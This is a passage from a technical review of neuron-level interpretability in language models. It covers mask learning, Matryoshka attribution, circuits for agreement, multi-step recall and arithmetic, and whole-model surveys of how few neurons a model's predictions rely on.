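The penalty uses separate shares for neurons and heads. Because neurons outnumber heads by roughly 100 to 1, selecting a head adds about 100 times as much to the penalty as selecting a neuron. If the penalty used the share of all components instead, selecting a whole head would add no more than selecting one neuron. In Gemma-2-9B, the masks trained with separate shares contained no heads.

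Each mask was trained on five phrasings of a question and evaluated on two others. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected components lowered accuracy on the target combination by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts and formats changed by at most 8%. Inserting the components' activations into prompts with a placeholder recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. The larger Gemma-2-27B showed the same pattern on two relations, with losses of 10% to 93% on the target and at most 2% elsewhere.

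Elhelo and colleagues argue that these results rule out a single shared store of facts. Removing the selected neurons did not damage every format, as it should if they stored the fact itself. It also did not damage every fact in the format they were selected for, which would be expected if they only read out answers for that format. The selections for different formats barely overlapped, even after the researchers dropped an initial rule that forced them to be disjoint. The average overlap between the neuron sets (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set) was then 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random neurons from the same layers.

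The evidence for separate neurons is good, but the evidence against any shared store is weaker, because the training loss favours separation. If a fact depends partly on neurons that serve all formats, removing them would violate the third requirement, so training leaves them out and selects neurons specific to one format. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that for some combinations this requirement limits how far a mask can suppress its target. A drop of 29% is compatible with a large role for shared neurons. Dropping the rule against overlap doesn't settle whether a shared store exists, because the specificity requirements stayed in place.

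Evidence from training, which does not involve masks, also supports the idea that knowledge depends on format. The researchers checked whether OLMo-3-7B, after learning a fact in one format, could also use it in other formats it had already mastered. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, it could not do so by the expected point in training.

The model could also sometimes recall a fact without the removed neurons. On questions about the countries of landmarks, removing the neurons for the format in use lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned step by step before answering. Removing the neurons for a different format lowered direct accuracy by at most 8%, but lowered accuracy with reasoning by 11% to 31%. Reasoning therefore seems to draw on neurons for several formats.

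Single neurons may also be too coarse a unit for isolating facts. The mask framework comes from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023), which compared masks over neurons with masks over individual weights in GPT-2 models. On facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, removing the selected neurons raised perplexity by 716 on the target facts and by 22 on other facts. Removing selected weights raised it by 591 on the target facts and slightly lowered it on the others. A mask over neurons has to keep or remove the whole neuron even if it contributes to several facts, while a mask over weights can remove some of its connections and keep the rest.

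### Irrelevant and redundant neurons

Mask learning is good at removing irrelevant neurons. If a neuron has no effect on the output, its mask value doesn't affect the task loss, so the penalty pushes that value to zero. With counterfactual ablation, the penalty also removes neurons that have the same activation on both prompts, which can include neurons the whole model depends on. With zero ablation, those neurons would be among the last removed, unless the loss also included a specificity requirement.

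Redundant neurons are harder to handle. In the two-neuron model from the first section, m = min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1. Under zero ablation, the masked output is

m = min(1, z_a + z_b)

With a budget of one neuron, the mask can keep either a or b and preserve the full output. A penalty on the number of neurons kept has two equally good solutions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the starting values or random noise determine which one training finds. With an L1 penalty, every mask whose values add up to 1 is equally good, including (0.5, 0.5). If a researcher then rounds this mask by keeping only neurons with values above 0.5, the rounding removes both neurons and the output falls from 1 to 0.

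A trained mask with one neuron thus correctly shows how few neurons are enough, but it gives no information about the neuron left out. If we add a necessity requirement, as Elhelo and colleagues did, the mask must select both a and b, because removing only one of them leaves the output at 1. Patching in the reverse direction, as in the section on interventions, also reveals both neurons.

Alternative solutions also occur in real models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves that, for a certain class of models, entirely disjoint circuits for the same task exist. A neuron that appears in the mask from every repeated training run is therefore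 probably harder to replace than one that appears in a third of them, although a bias in the search could also explain its consistency.

### Matryoshka attribution

A conventional mask selects neurons for one level of sparsity. If a researcher finds 200 neurons and wants the best 50, the trained mask may not rank them usefully, and the usual solution is to train again with a larger sparsity penalty. Matryoshka attribution, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains a single ranking that works for lists of any length, without a sparsity penalty. Each neuron has a score s_j, which starts at 0. Every training step goes as follows.

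1. Choose a random budget k between 1 and n − 1, where n is the number of neurons.
2. Choose a prompt and its counterfactual.
3. Find the shift c_k for which the mask values z_j = σ(s_j + c_k) add up to k. The sum rises steadily with the shift, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval.
4. Run the model on the original prompt. Each neuron's activation becomes z_j times the value it computes in this run plus (1 − z_j) times its value on the counterfactual prompt. Arora and colleagues call this a soft intervention.
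5. Measure the loss, such as the negative logit difference, and use its gradient to update the scores.

For example, take two neurons with scores of 2 and 0 and a budget of k = 1. The shift is −1, which gives mask values of σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27. They add up to 1, so the mask spends the budget mostly on the first neuron. With four neurons, the budget can vary:

| Score | Mask value at k = 1 | Mask value at k = 2 | Mask value at k = 3 |
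|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The order of the neurons is the same in every column, and each neuron's mask value rises with the budget, so increasing k adds neurons without replacing any. Training with small budgets sorts the top of the ranking, because the behaviour survives only if the most important neurons have the highest scores, and training with large budgets helps to sort the neurons further down. After training, the 50 highest-scoring neurons are the circuit for k = 50, and they are also part of the circuit for k = 200.

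The shift c_k also means that only the differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score lowers the shift by 5. Neurons that work against the behaviour end up with lower scores than irrelevant ones.

In the two-neuron model, training doesn't rank one neuron above the other because they are redundant. The only possible budget is 1, so the mask values always add up to 1 and the output is always 1. Both scores therefore stay at 0, and a researcher who needs a single neuron has to choose arbitrarily.

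### How the first update relates to gradient methods

The update rule shows how mask learning extends the gradient methods of the previous section. Let e_j be a neuron's attribution patching estimate for the logit difference, measured in the partly ablated model. With ordinary gradient descent and a learning rate of η, the score changes by

η × z_j (1 − z_j) × (e_j − ē)

where ē is a weighted average of all the estimates, with weights z_j (1 − z_j). A neuron rises if restoring it helps more than restoring the average neuron. The factor z_j (1 − z_j) is largest at z_j = 0.5, so the update concentrates on neurons close to the boundary between keeping and ablating.

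In the first section's example, one neuron has an activation of 4 on the plural prompt and 1 on the singular prompt, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference, so e is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The other neuron has an activation of 4 on both prompts, so e is 0. The scores start at 0 and k = 1, so both mask values are 0.5 and the average estimate is 0.75. With a learning rate of 1, the first score rises by 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19 and the second falls by the same amount. The first update to each score is the activation difference times the gradient, minus the average estimate, all multiplied by a constant.

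Integrated gradients appears when we average over the random budget. All scores are equal at the start, so every mask value is t = k/n. A budget of 10% of the neurons puts every neuron a tenth of the way from its counterfactual state to its normal one, and a budget of 90% puts it nine tenths of the way. Choosing k at random therefore means choosing a random point on the path that IG follows. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected first update is proportional to

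IG_j − (average IG of all neurons)

up to a small error that shrinks as the number of neurons grows. In this version of IG, the gradient at point t has a weight of 6t(1 − t). The middle of the path has a weight of 1.5 and the ends have almost none, whereas standard IG weights all points equally. A different distribution of budgets changes the weights. If small budgets are more likely, in what is called a log-uniform schedule, the weight becomes 2(1 − t), which favours the sparse end.

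After the first update, the mask keeps more of some neurons than of others, whereas IG moves all neurons along the path together. Later gradients come from a model with low-ranked neurons mostly ablated, which is close to how researchers test a circuit. Training can therefore correct a neuron's initial estimate if interactions with other neurons made it misleading.

The link to IG also depends on the optimiser. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, plus a small constant ε. If ε is tiny, the first update depends only on the gradient's sign, so a neuron with a large effect rises no faster than one with a small effect. When scoring individual neurons, Arora and colleagues found that Adam with the usual ε of 10^−8 worked worse than plain gradient descent, and that raising ε to 0.01 fixed the problem.

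### The cost of training a mask

Mask learning has many more settings than gradient methods. Older versions require a learning rate, a penalty weight and usually a schedule for the temperature or the penalty. The hard concrete baseline that Arora and colleagues tested also adjusts two multipliers during training to reach a target sparsity and phases in the penalty over 83% of the run. They say such methods are often unstable. Matryoshka attribution removes the penalty and its settings but still needs a suitable learning rate and, for neurons, a suitable ε.

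Training one ranking for all sparsity levels saves the most compute. The older methods needed a separate run for each level, which took about 50 times as much compute. The selections from these separate runs were still almost nested. On average, 97% of the components in a smaller selection also appeared in a larger one with the annealed sigmoid, and 90% with hard concrete masks. A single ranking therefore loses little on these tasks, but the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and selections of individual neurons might be less consistent.

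For neurons, Matryoshka attribution trained for 5,000 steps per task. Each step used one backward pass, so the total matches ten-step IG on 500 prompt pairs. The method ranks first on a public benchmark of circuit methods, which a later section examines. Training takes much more compute when every fact needs its own masks. Elhelo and colleagues used about five GPU hours per fact, or about 2,200 GPU hours for 437 facts.

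Training with partial masks also creates a mismatch, because the final test keeps or ablates each neuron completely. A model may work well with 1,000 neurons half on but fail with 500 fully on. Arora and colleagues tried hard selections during training with a straight-through estimator, but this produced very poor rankings on one task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, and soft masks were better overall. Researchers therefore need to test the final selection with a hard mask. They should use held-out data, because training thousands of mask values on a few prompts can also fit the wording of those prompts.

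## Circuits for single tasks: how few neurons are enough

For a few narrow tasks, researchers have measured how much of a behaviour a small set of neurons can account for. They build short prompts from templates, so the right answer is always clear and counterfactual prompts are easy to write. The resulting circuits contain from 18 to several hundred neurons, depending on which other parts of the model the researchers leave active and how they count neurons.

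### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of sentence. For each kind, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 held-out pairs.

| Position of the verb | Original prompt | Right verb | Counterfactual prompt | Right verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after the subject | The parents | are | The parent | is |
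| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

They kept the k neurons with the highest average scores, set all other neurons to their mean activations, and repeated this for different values of k. They measured the output as the logit difference between the two verb forms.

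With scores from integrated gradients (IG), circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates. Earlier comparisons that treated output coordinates as neurons therefore made neurons look much worse than they are. Each neuron's contribution is spread over all 4,096 output coordinates. The top-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the top-scoring neurons came from many layers.

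With IG, circuits still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features for the same quality. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs. If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs, because a circuit could include an SAE's whole error term as a single unit. Neurons also came close to SAE features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

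Many of the neurons have recognisable roles. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the top-scoring neurons at the subject and preposition are mostly in middle layers and respond to grammatical number. One of them, in layer 17, is active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, most of the top-scoring neurons are in late layers and relate to the verb's form.

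Counterfactual prompts are hard to write for ordinary text, so the researchers repeated the scoring with only the original prompts and a baseline of zero. MLP neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than IG. This only partly tests how the method would work on ordinary text, because the prompts still came from the four templates and the output measure still compared the correct verb form with the incorrect one.

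A circuit also includes the connections among its neurons. To score the connection from neuron s to neuron t, the researchers estimated what share of t's activation came from s and multiplied it by t's own score:

flow(s → t) = (contribution of s to h_t) / h_t × score(t)

If t has an activation of 2, of which s contributes 0.5, and t's score is 0.8, the flow is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, which allow up to 500,000 connections per prompt, they kept only the strongest connections and needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. Agreement is therefore much sparser in neurons than in connections, and an average of 100 connections per neuron is far too many to read as a diagram.

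### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Agreement mostly requires carrying one piece of information from the subject to the verb. Arora and colleagues also traced a task with an intermediate step, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could answer this by first recalling Texas and then Austin. Earlier work on Claude had found such steps using separately trained features, and Arora and colleagues tested whether they could also find them using plain neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model.

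The output measure was the sum of the five highest logits. The researchers removed 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. For the Dallas question, 257 of the remaining neurons had a score of at least 0.5% of the total. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written from examples of text that activates each neuron. They sorted the 23 into six groups that matched the earlier work.

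| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

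They then studied a single "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions. Multiplying its activation by factors between 0 and 2 switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. This is stronger evidence than any of the group results because it covers many questions and changes only one neuron.

Because the researchers picked the neurons by hand, it is unclear how complete the six-group explanation is. Steering shows that the groups can influence the answer, but not that 23 neurons are enough to produce it or what the other 234 do. The researchers chose neurons whose descriptions made sense to them, and they already knew which groups the earlier work had found. Another team might have picked different neurons from the same 257 and reached a different explanation. The researchers also chose the factor for each group separately, and reversing an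 activation and multiplying it by four changes it far more than removing it does. A stronger test would apply the same factors to random groups from the same 257 neurons.

The output measure adds another uncertainty, because a neuron that raises the five highest logits equally gets a high score even though it doesn't affect which answer comes first.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

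*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated most of these manual steps. For each neuron and prompt, it computes how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to the logit of each likely next token.

The system then measures how similar two neurons are. If p is the cosine similarity of their input lists and q that of their output lists, the combined similarity is

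2pq / (p + q)

with negative values of p and q set to zero. Two neurons with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 get 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons therefore count as similar only if they respond to the same words and also promote the same answers. A standard clustering algorithm uses these similarities to divide the neurons into groups. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand.

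One language model then writes several descriptions of each group, and another predicts the group's lists from each description. The system keeps the description with the highest correlation between predicted and actual values. On the hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, the average correlation for inputs was 0.77 for the model's descriptions and 0.78 for a human expert's. For outputs, it was 0.81 for the model's and 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison favored the model because it used the best of the model's 20 attempts.

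Arora and colleagues divided the neurons for the 50 capital questions into 64 groups and set one group at a time to zero. On the Dallas question, the intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Of the 25 groups they list for this question, 22 left "Austin" at 94% or more, including some labelled for other places, such as "Hawaii Hilo". In Alibaba's larger Qwen3 32B, only two of the 16 listed groups had a substantial effect, and zeroing either one lowered "Austin" to below 3%.

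These results support the idea of separate steps for the state and the capital without relying on anyone's choice of neurons. They also suggest that a high attribution score is often a poor guide to a neuron's importance for the final answer, since most of the groups hardly mattered when removed alone.

ADAG's labels were less reliable for a more open-ended behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes gives dangerous medical advice to a user who is in a hurry and has lost track of their pills. The researchers traced circuits for more than 150 variants of this prompt, formed 20 groups, and steered them on the original prompt. Without steering, 28% of responses were harmful.

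| Label of the group | Harmful responses with the group set to zero | Harmful responses with its activations doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The "pills safety redirect" group behaves as its label suggests, but two other groups do the opposite. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice instead of making it more common, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful advice instead of lowering it. One possible reason is that the system traces contributions to the first token of the response, while the harm depends on the tokens that follow.

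### Neurons that add in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) first located the result of a computation, then looked for the neurons that produce it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What is six months after August?", and plain sums of numbers up to 100. Their search had three steps.

1. Find where the answer appears. They trained a small set of directions in the residual stream so that patching only the part of the vector along those directions would change the answer in a predictable way. At the last token, they could isolate the two inputs just before the MLP block of layer 18 and the result just after it. This was true of all four tasks, with some blurring of the inputs for plain sums.
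2. Find the neurons that write there. For each neuron in that block, they computed the share of its output vector's length that lies within the directions for the result:

   ω_j = (length of the part of d_j within the directions) / (length of d_j)

They kept neurons with ω_j above 0.4. For comparison, a random vector with 4,096 coordinates would score about √(16/4096) = 0.06 on the 16 directions used for addition.
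3. Ablate the neurons. The search selected 28 of the 14,336 neurons for addition. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in layer 18 lowered it only to 86%.

General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result, because removing over 14,000 other neurons did far less harm than removing these 28. The 28 were also selected without using ablation results, so ablation is a more independent test of them than it would be of a mask trained to pass that test.

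The same search on the other tasks selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28. The model evidently reuses one mechanism for addition, and patching the learned directions from one task into another supported this. When the researchers patched from a question about months into a sum, the model usually produced the number they expected, though it sometimes gave that number plus 100. For six months after August, the expected number was 14, because August is the eighth month. Patching from 6 + 8 into a question about months produced "February". When the model got a question about months wrong, patching still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the result into a month.

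The 28 neurons represent a sum as positions on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each neuron belongs to one circle. On a circle with period T, the number n has the angle 360° × n/T. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angle is 0° at period 2, 144° at period 5 and 72° at period 10. The number 32 has the same three angles, but the two numbers differ on the circle with period 20, where 22 is at 36° and 32 is at 216°. On each circle, the neurons' output vectors, multiplied by their activations, add up to a vector that points to the angle of the sum.

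The gated MLP block helps combine the two inputs. In questions about hours, for example, one neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its other factor responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is a signal for sums that also leave a remainder of 1. In questions about months, hours and weekdays, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between their two factors this way.

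The figure of 28 applies to one layer of one model. When only those 28 neurons were left in layer 18, most of the errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the search probably missed some neurons with long periods. Later layers also take part. In 10,000 sums, Arora and colleagues found neurons in layers 19 to 31 whose attribution scores identified the last digit of the answer. They also looked for neurons that track remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found clear examples only for 2 and 5, the only numbers in that range that divide 10, which independently supports the base-10 account.

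Small groups of addition neurons can look unimportant when removed alone. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to divide the neurons for addition into 256 groups. On 18 + 24, neither zeroing nor doubling any single group changed the top answer of 42. The groups separate neurons by function, so when one is changed, the others still supply most of the information about the sum. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2, probability shifted to neighbouring answers, such as an odd number in place of an even one. Zeroing all 28 neurons did far more damage. Because their role is well understood, these neurons are also a good test case for attribution scores that take less compute.

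### How an agreement circuit shrinks during training

A model may perform a task well long before its circuit becomes sparse. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed Pythia-1b, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m. Their sentences had a phrase between subject and verb, as in "The key to the cabinet". They used two measures:

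necessity = (G − G_mean) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_counterfactual)

G is the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. G_mean is this difference after mean ablation of the chosen components, and G_swap is the difference after replacing those components' values with their values from the counterfactual prompt. G_counterfactual is the difference for the same two verbs on the counterfactual prompt, and is normally negative. Sufficiency here measures whether the components can switch the verb, which faithfulness does not.

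Pythia-1b answered 99% of the test pairs correctly at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it took about 555 neurons at the subject to reach 50% on both measures. That number fell to about 83 by step 5,000 and 21 by step 18,000, and was 31 at the end. Most runs of the smaller model also needed far fewer neurons by the end, although the decline was not always steady. In two runs disrupted by sudden rises in error during training, the number jumped again, and one finished with 255.

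The attention heads that carry grammatical number to the verb also changed. Early in training, Pythia-1b relied mainly on two heads in its last layer, but by the end it relied mainly on one in layer 13. A circuit found at one checkpoint may therefore be out of date at the next, even if the model's answers stay the same.

The researchers also measured how much of the improvement from the 1,024 highest-ranked neurons at each checkpoint came from the top 16. The table gives this share, with improvement measured against a circuit containing only attention heads. Of the two RelP variants in the table, direct scoring blocks gradients that pass through other MLP blocks, while total scoring lets them through.

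| Training step | Scoring | Top 16's share of necessity gain | Top 16's share of sufficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Direct | 12.2% | 17.8% |
| 2,000 | Total | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| 143,000 | Direct | 51.7% | 64.6% |
| 143,000 | Total | 54.9% | 66.3% |

Both variants show the same concentration, but many of the neurons they select differ. They share 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. Two random sets of 1,024 from the model's 131,072 neurons would share about 8. The top of the ranking is robust, but which neurons appear further down depends heavily on whether a neuron gets credit for effects that pass through later MLP blocks. Switching from a counterfactual to a zero baseline mattered much less, with 944 of the top 1,024 neurons in common.

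This makes sparse circuits easier to identify than diffuse ones. When a behaviour depends on a few dozen neurons, researchers using different scores are likely to find mostly the same ones, but when it depends on hundreds, they can show that the circuit is large without being sure which neurons belong to it.

### What templates can show about sparsity

For the final version of Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a smaller circuit, partly by hand, from 18 neurons and the attention head in layer 13. Ten of the neurons are at the subject and are strongly active on plural nouns but not singular ones. The other eight are at the last token, where three promote the right verb and five oppose it. Mean ablation of the circuit lowered G from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Inserting values from the counterfactual prompt lowered G to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%.

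Much of this comes from the attention head, which alone has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. Adding the 18 neurons raises necessity by 11 percentage points and sufficiency by 15. The Llama circuits of about 200 neurons also operate with all attention blocks intact. A small number of neurons may be enough only because attention performs much of the computation.

Neuron counts from templates also omit any processing that all the prompts share, because mean ablation preserves it. In Pythia-1b, mean ablation of the whole first MLP block at the subject cut the probability of the right verb by more than half. The researchers excluded that block from the circuit's scope because it may build the number signal that the circuit then carries. The count of 18 neurons therefore covers carrying and using grammatical number, but not recognising the noun.

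Within those limits, a circuit found with one template can also work on other sentences. The 18-neuron circuit had a sufficiency of 78% to 89% on three other sentence structures, and 82% on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia. It also worked with new subjects and verbs. But adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", lowered sufficiency to 42%, and the swap no longer reversed the model's preference on average. The neurons at the last token may work only directly after a noun, in which case other neurons would be needed after an adverb. A count from one template is therefore best read as the number of neurons needed for one contrast in one kind of sentence, and agreement in general probably requires more.

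## Surveys of whole models: how much behaviour rests on few neurons

Several 2026 studies surveyed whole models to measure how much of their everyday behaviour depends on a few neurons. The circuits in the previous section can't show this, because researchers found each one by starting from a chosen task. Some of the studies looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together on ordinary text, and others counted how many neurons a model needs to predict each token. The results added to a dispute over whether single neurons are meaningful units after all.

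### Finding groups of neurons without choosing a task

Shilov and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, call their method neuron community discovery. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B in four steps.

1. Score every neuron at the last token of each of ten million prompts, taken from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. The score is the absolute value of h_j × ∂ log p / ∂h_j, where p is the probability of the model's top prediction. This is attribution patching with a replacement value of zero, ignoring signs. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
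2. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists far more often than chance would produce.
3. Use a standard clustering algorithm to divide the network of links into tightly connected groups, called communities, and discard groups of more than 128 neurons.
4. Test each community by ablation on another ten million prompts.

To check the first step, the researchers looked for the layer-18 arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found by a different method. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays.

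The second step has to correct for neurons that often appear on the lists. Suppose two neurons are each listed for 1% of the ten million prompts. Even if they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. The researchers required a count at least eight standard deviations above chance, which here means roughly 1,250 prompts. They also required at least five joint appearances, because the chance level for rare neurons is close to zero and three coincidences could otherwise be enough to pass.

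The clustering algorithm's resolution setting determines how strong the links within a group must be. Higher resolutions give smaller, tighter groups. No single value suits every behaviour, so the researchers used six and pooled the results. At any one resolution, each neuron can belong to only one group, even if it takes part in several behaviours.

The fourth step combines three tests. For a community with neurons in layers 5, 8 and 12, the researchers test all three layers together and shorter stretches of the list, such as layers 8 and 12. Each time, they measure the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction.

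| Test | Neurons set to zero in the tested layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons outside the community | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons | At least 0.7 |

The sufficiency and layer necessity tests leave in place the 17 neurons that matter on a large share of all text. The layer necessity test rules out trivial successes, where the model can do without every MLP neuron in the tested layers and so keeping any group would preserve the prediction. If the intact model is certain of a token, a KL divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%.

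### How much text the communities cover

On 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least one community passed all three tests, counting communities that account for only one layer. This share, the coverage, falls to 8.7% if a single community has to account for at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Small communities contribute much of the coverage. With a limit of 16 neurons per community instead of 128, it is still 6.7% for at least one layer and 2.5% for at least eight.

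Coverage was 10.2% on the prompts used to find the communities and 10.3% on new ones, so the communities do not merely fit the original prompts. To see how much coverage was due to chance, the researchers did a smaller run with one million prompts in which they swapped neurons at random between communities, keeping each neuron in its layer and each community at its original size. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones, so about seven of the ten percentage points depend on having the right neurons together. Shuffled communities cover some prompts because each prompt has many chances to pass, with thousands of communities and many stretches of layers to test. A shuffled community can also contain one neuron that is powerful enough by itself, such as the copying neuron in layer 23 described earlier.

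Shilov and colleagues call a covered prompt "explained", but the explanation is partial because all three tests leave every attention block in place, along with every MLP block outside the tested layers. If a community passes in four of the model's 32 layers, we learn that a few neurons supply most of what those four MLP blocks contribute to the prediction, but not how the model arrived at it.

The true share of neuron-sparse behaviour could also be higher than 10.3%. The method looks only at the last token, so for "2+5=" it would miss any neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions. Its gradient score can overlook redundant neurons, and its clustering can separate neurons that work together. If a prediction survives the loss of any one MLP block because other blocks compensate, no community within a single layer can pass the tests. For the remaining 90% of prompts, the model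 may be using many neurons, or the search may have missed the few that matter.

### Phrases, punctuation and grammar

To see what the communities do, the researchers took the 5,281 they had found at one resolution that covered at least ten held-out prompts. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted these into classes by comparing predictions with and without each community.

| Class | Share of covered prompts | Share of communities |
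|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic vocabulary | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

One phrase community has six neurons that promote "each" when "each other" should follow, but not in other contexts. A pair of neurons in layer 29 suppresses the word "fraction". Without the pair, the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" rises from 21% to 74%. Few communities handle grammar, but they cover many prompts because a single group, such as the "an" neurons discussed earlier, is useful throughout English text.

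Computation is rare in this list. Retrieval and computation together make up 2.9% of the covered prompts, and the communities at this resolution cover only 5.7% of all prompts, so the two account for fewer than 0.2% of the total. One community of 42 neurons supports multiplication. The intact model completes "799 = 17 x" with 47, but without the community its top answer is 43. Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels may be wrong or too broad and that the method finds frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones. They speculate that training sets aside a few neurons for a computation when it is common and has to be exact, as with agreement or closing a bracket, but they have not tested this.

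### How many neurons each token needs

Another way to survey a model is to count the neurons it needs for any given token, whatever the task. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A shared expert also processes every token.

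The researchers, also from Goodfire, kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, separately for each token and layer. They left the shared expert alone. With only 7.8% of the routed neurons active, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. (The loss is the average negative log probability of the right next token.)

Activation size was a weak guide earlier to which ten neurons matter most for an answer. It can still identify thousands of neurons that hardly matter, because a neuron whose activation is close to zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Many neurons have near-zero activations most of the time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that the distribution of neuron activations in Gemma 3 4B has a sharp peak at zero and long tails in both directions.

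A 2.9% rise in average loss can come from a slight change on every token or from severe failures on a few. If a model's loss is 2.0, the increase is 0.058. If this is spread evenly, the probability of each correct token falls by about 6%. If it all comes from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens rises by 5.8, and the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 330.

The figure of 7.8% also depends on which neurons are counted. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the same model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the untouched shared expert is included. When all active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

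### Why the share falls while the number rises

Inneratom-ai applied the same test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing loss to rise by 2.9% each time. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons needed per token across all layers rose in every family.

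| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The two trends are compatible because

number needed = share needed × total number of neurons

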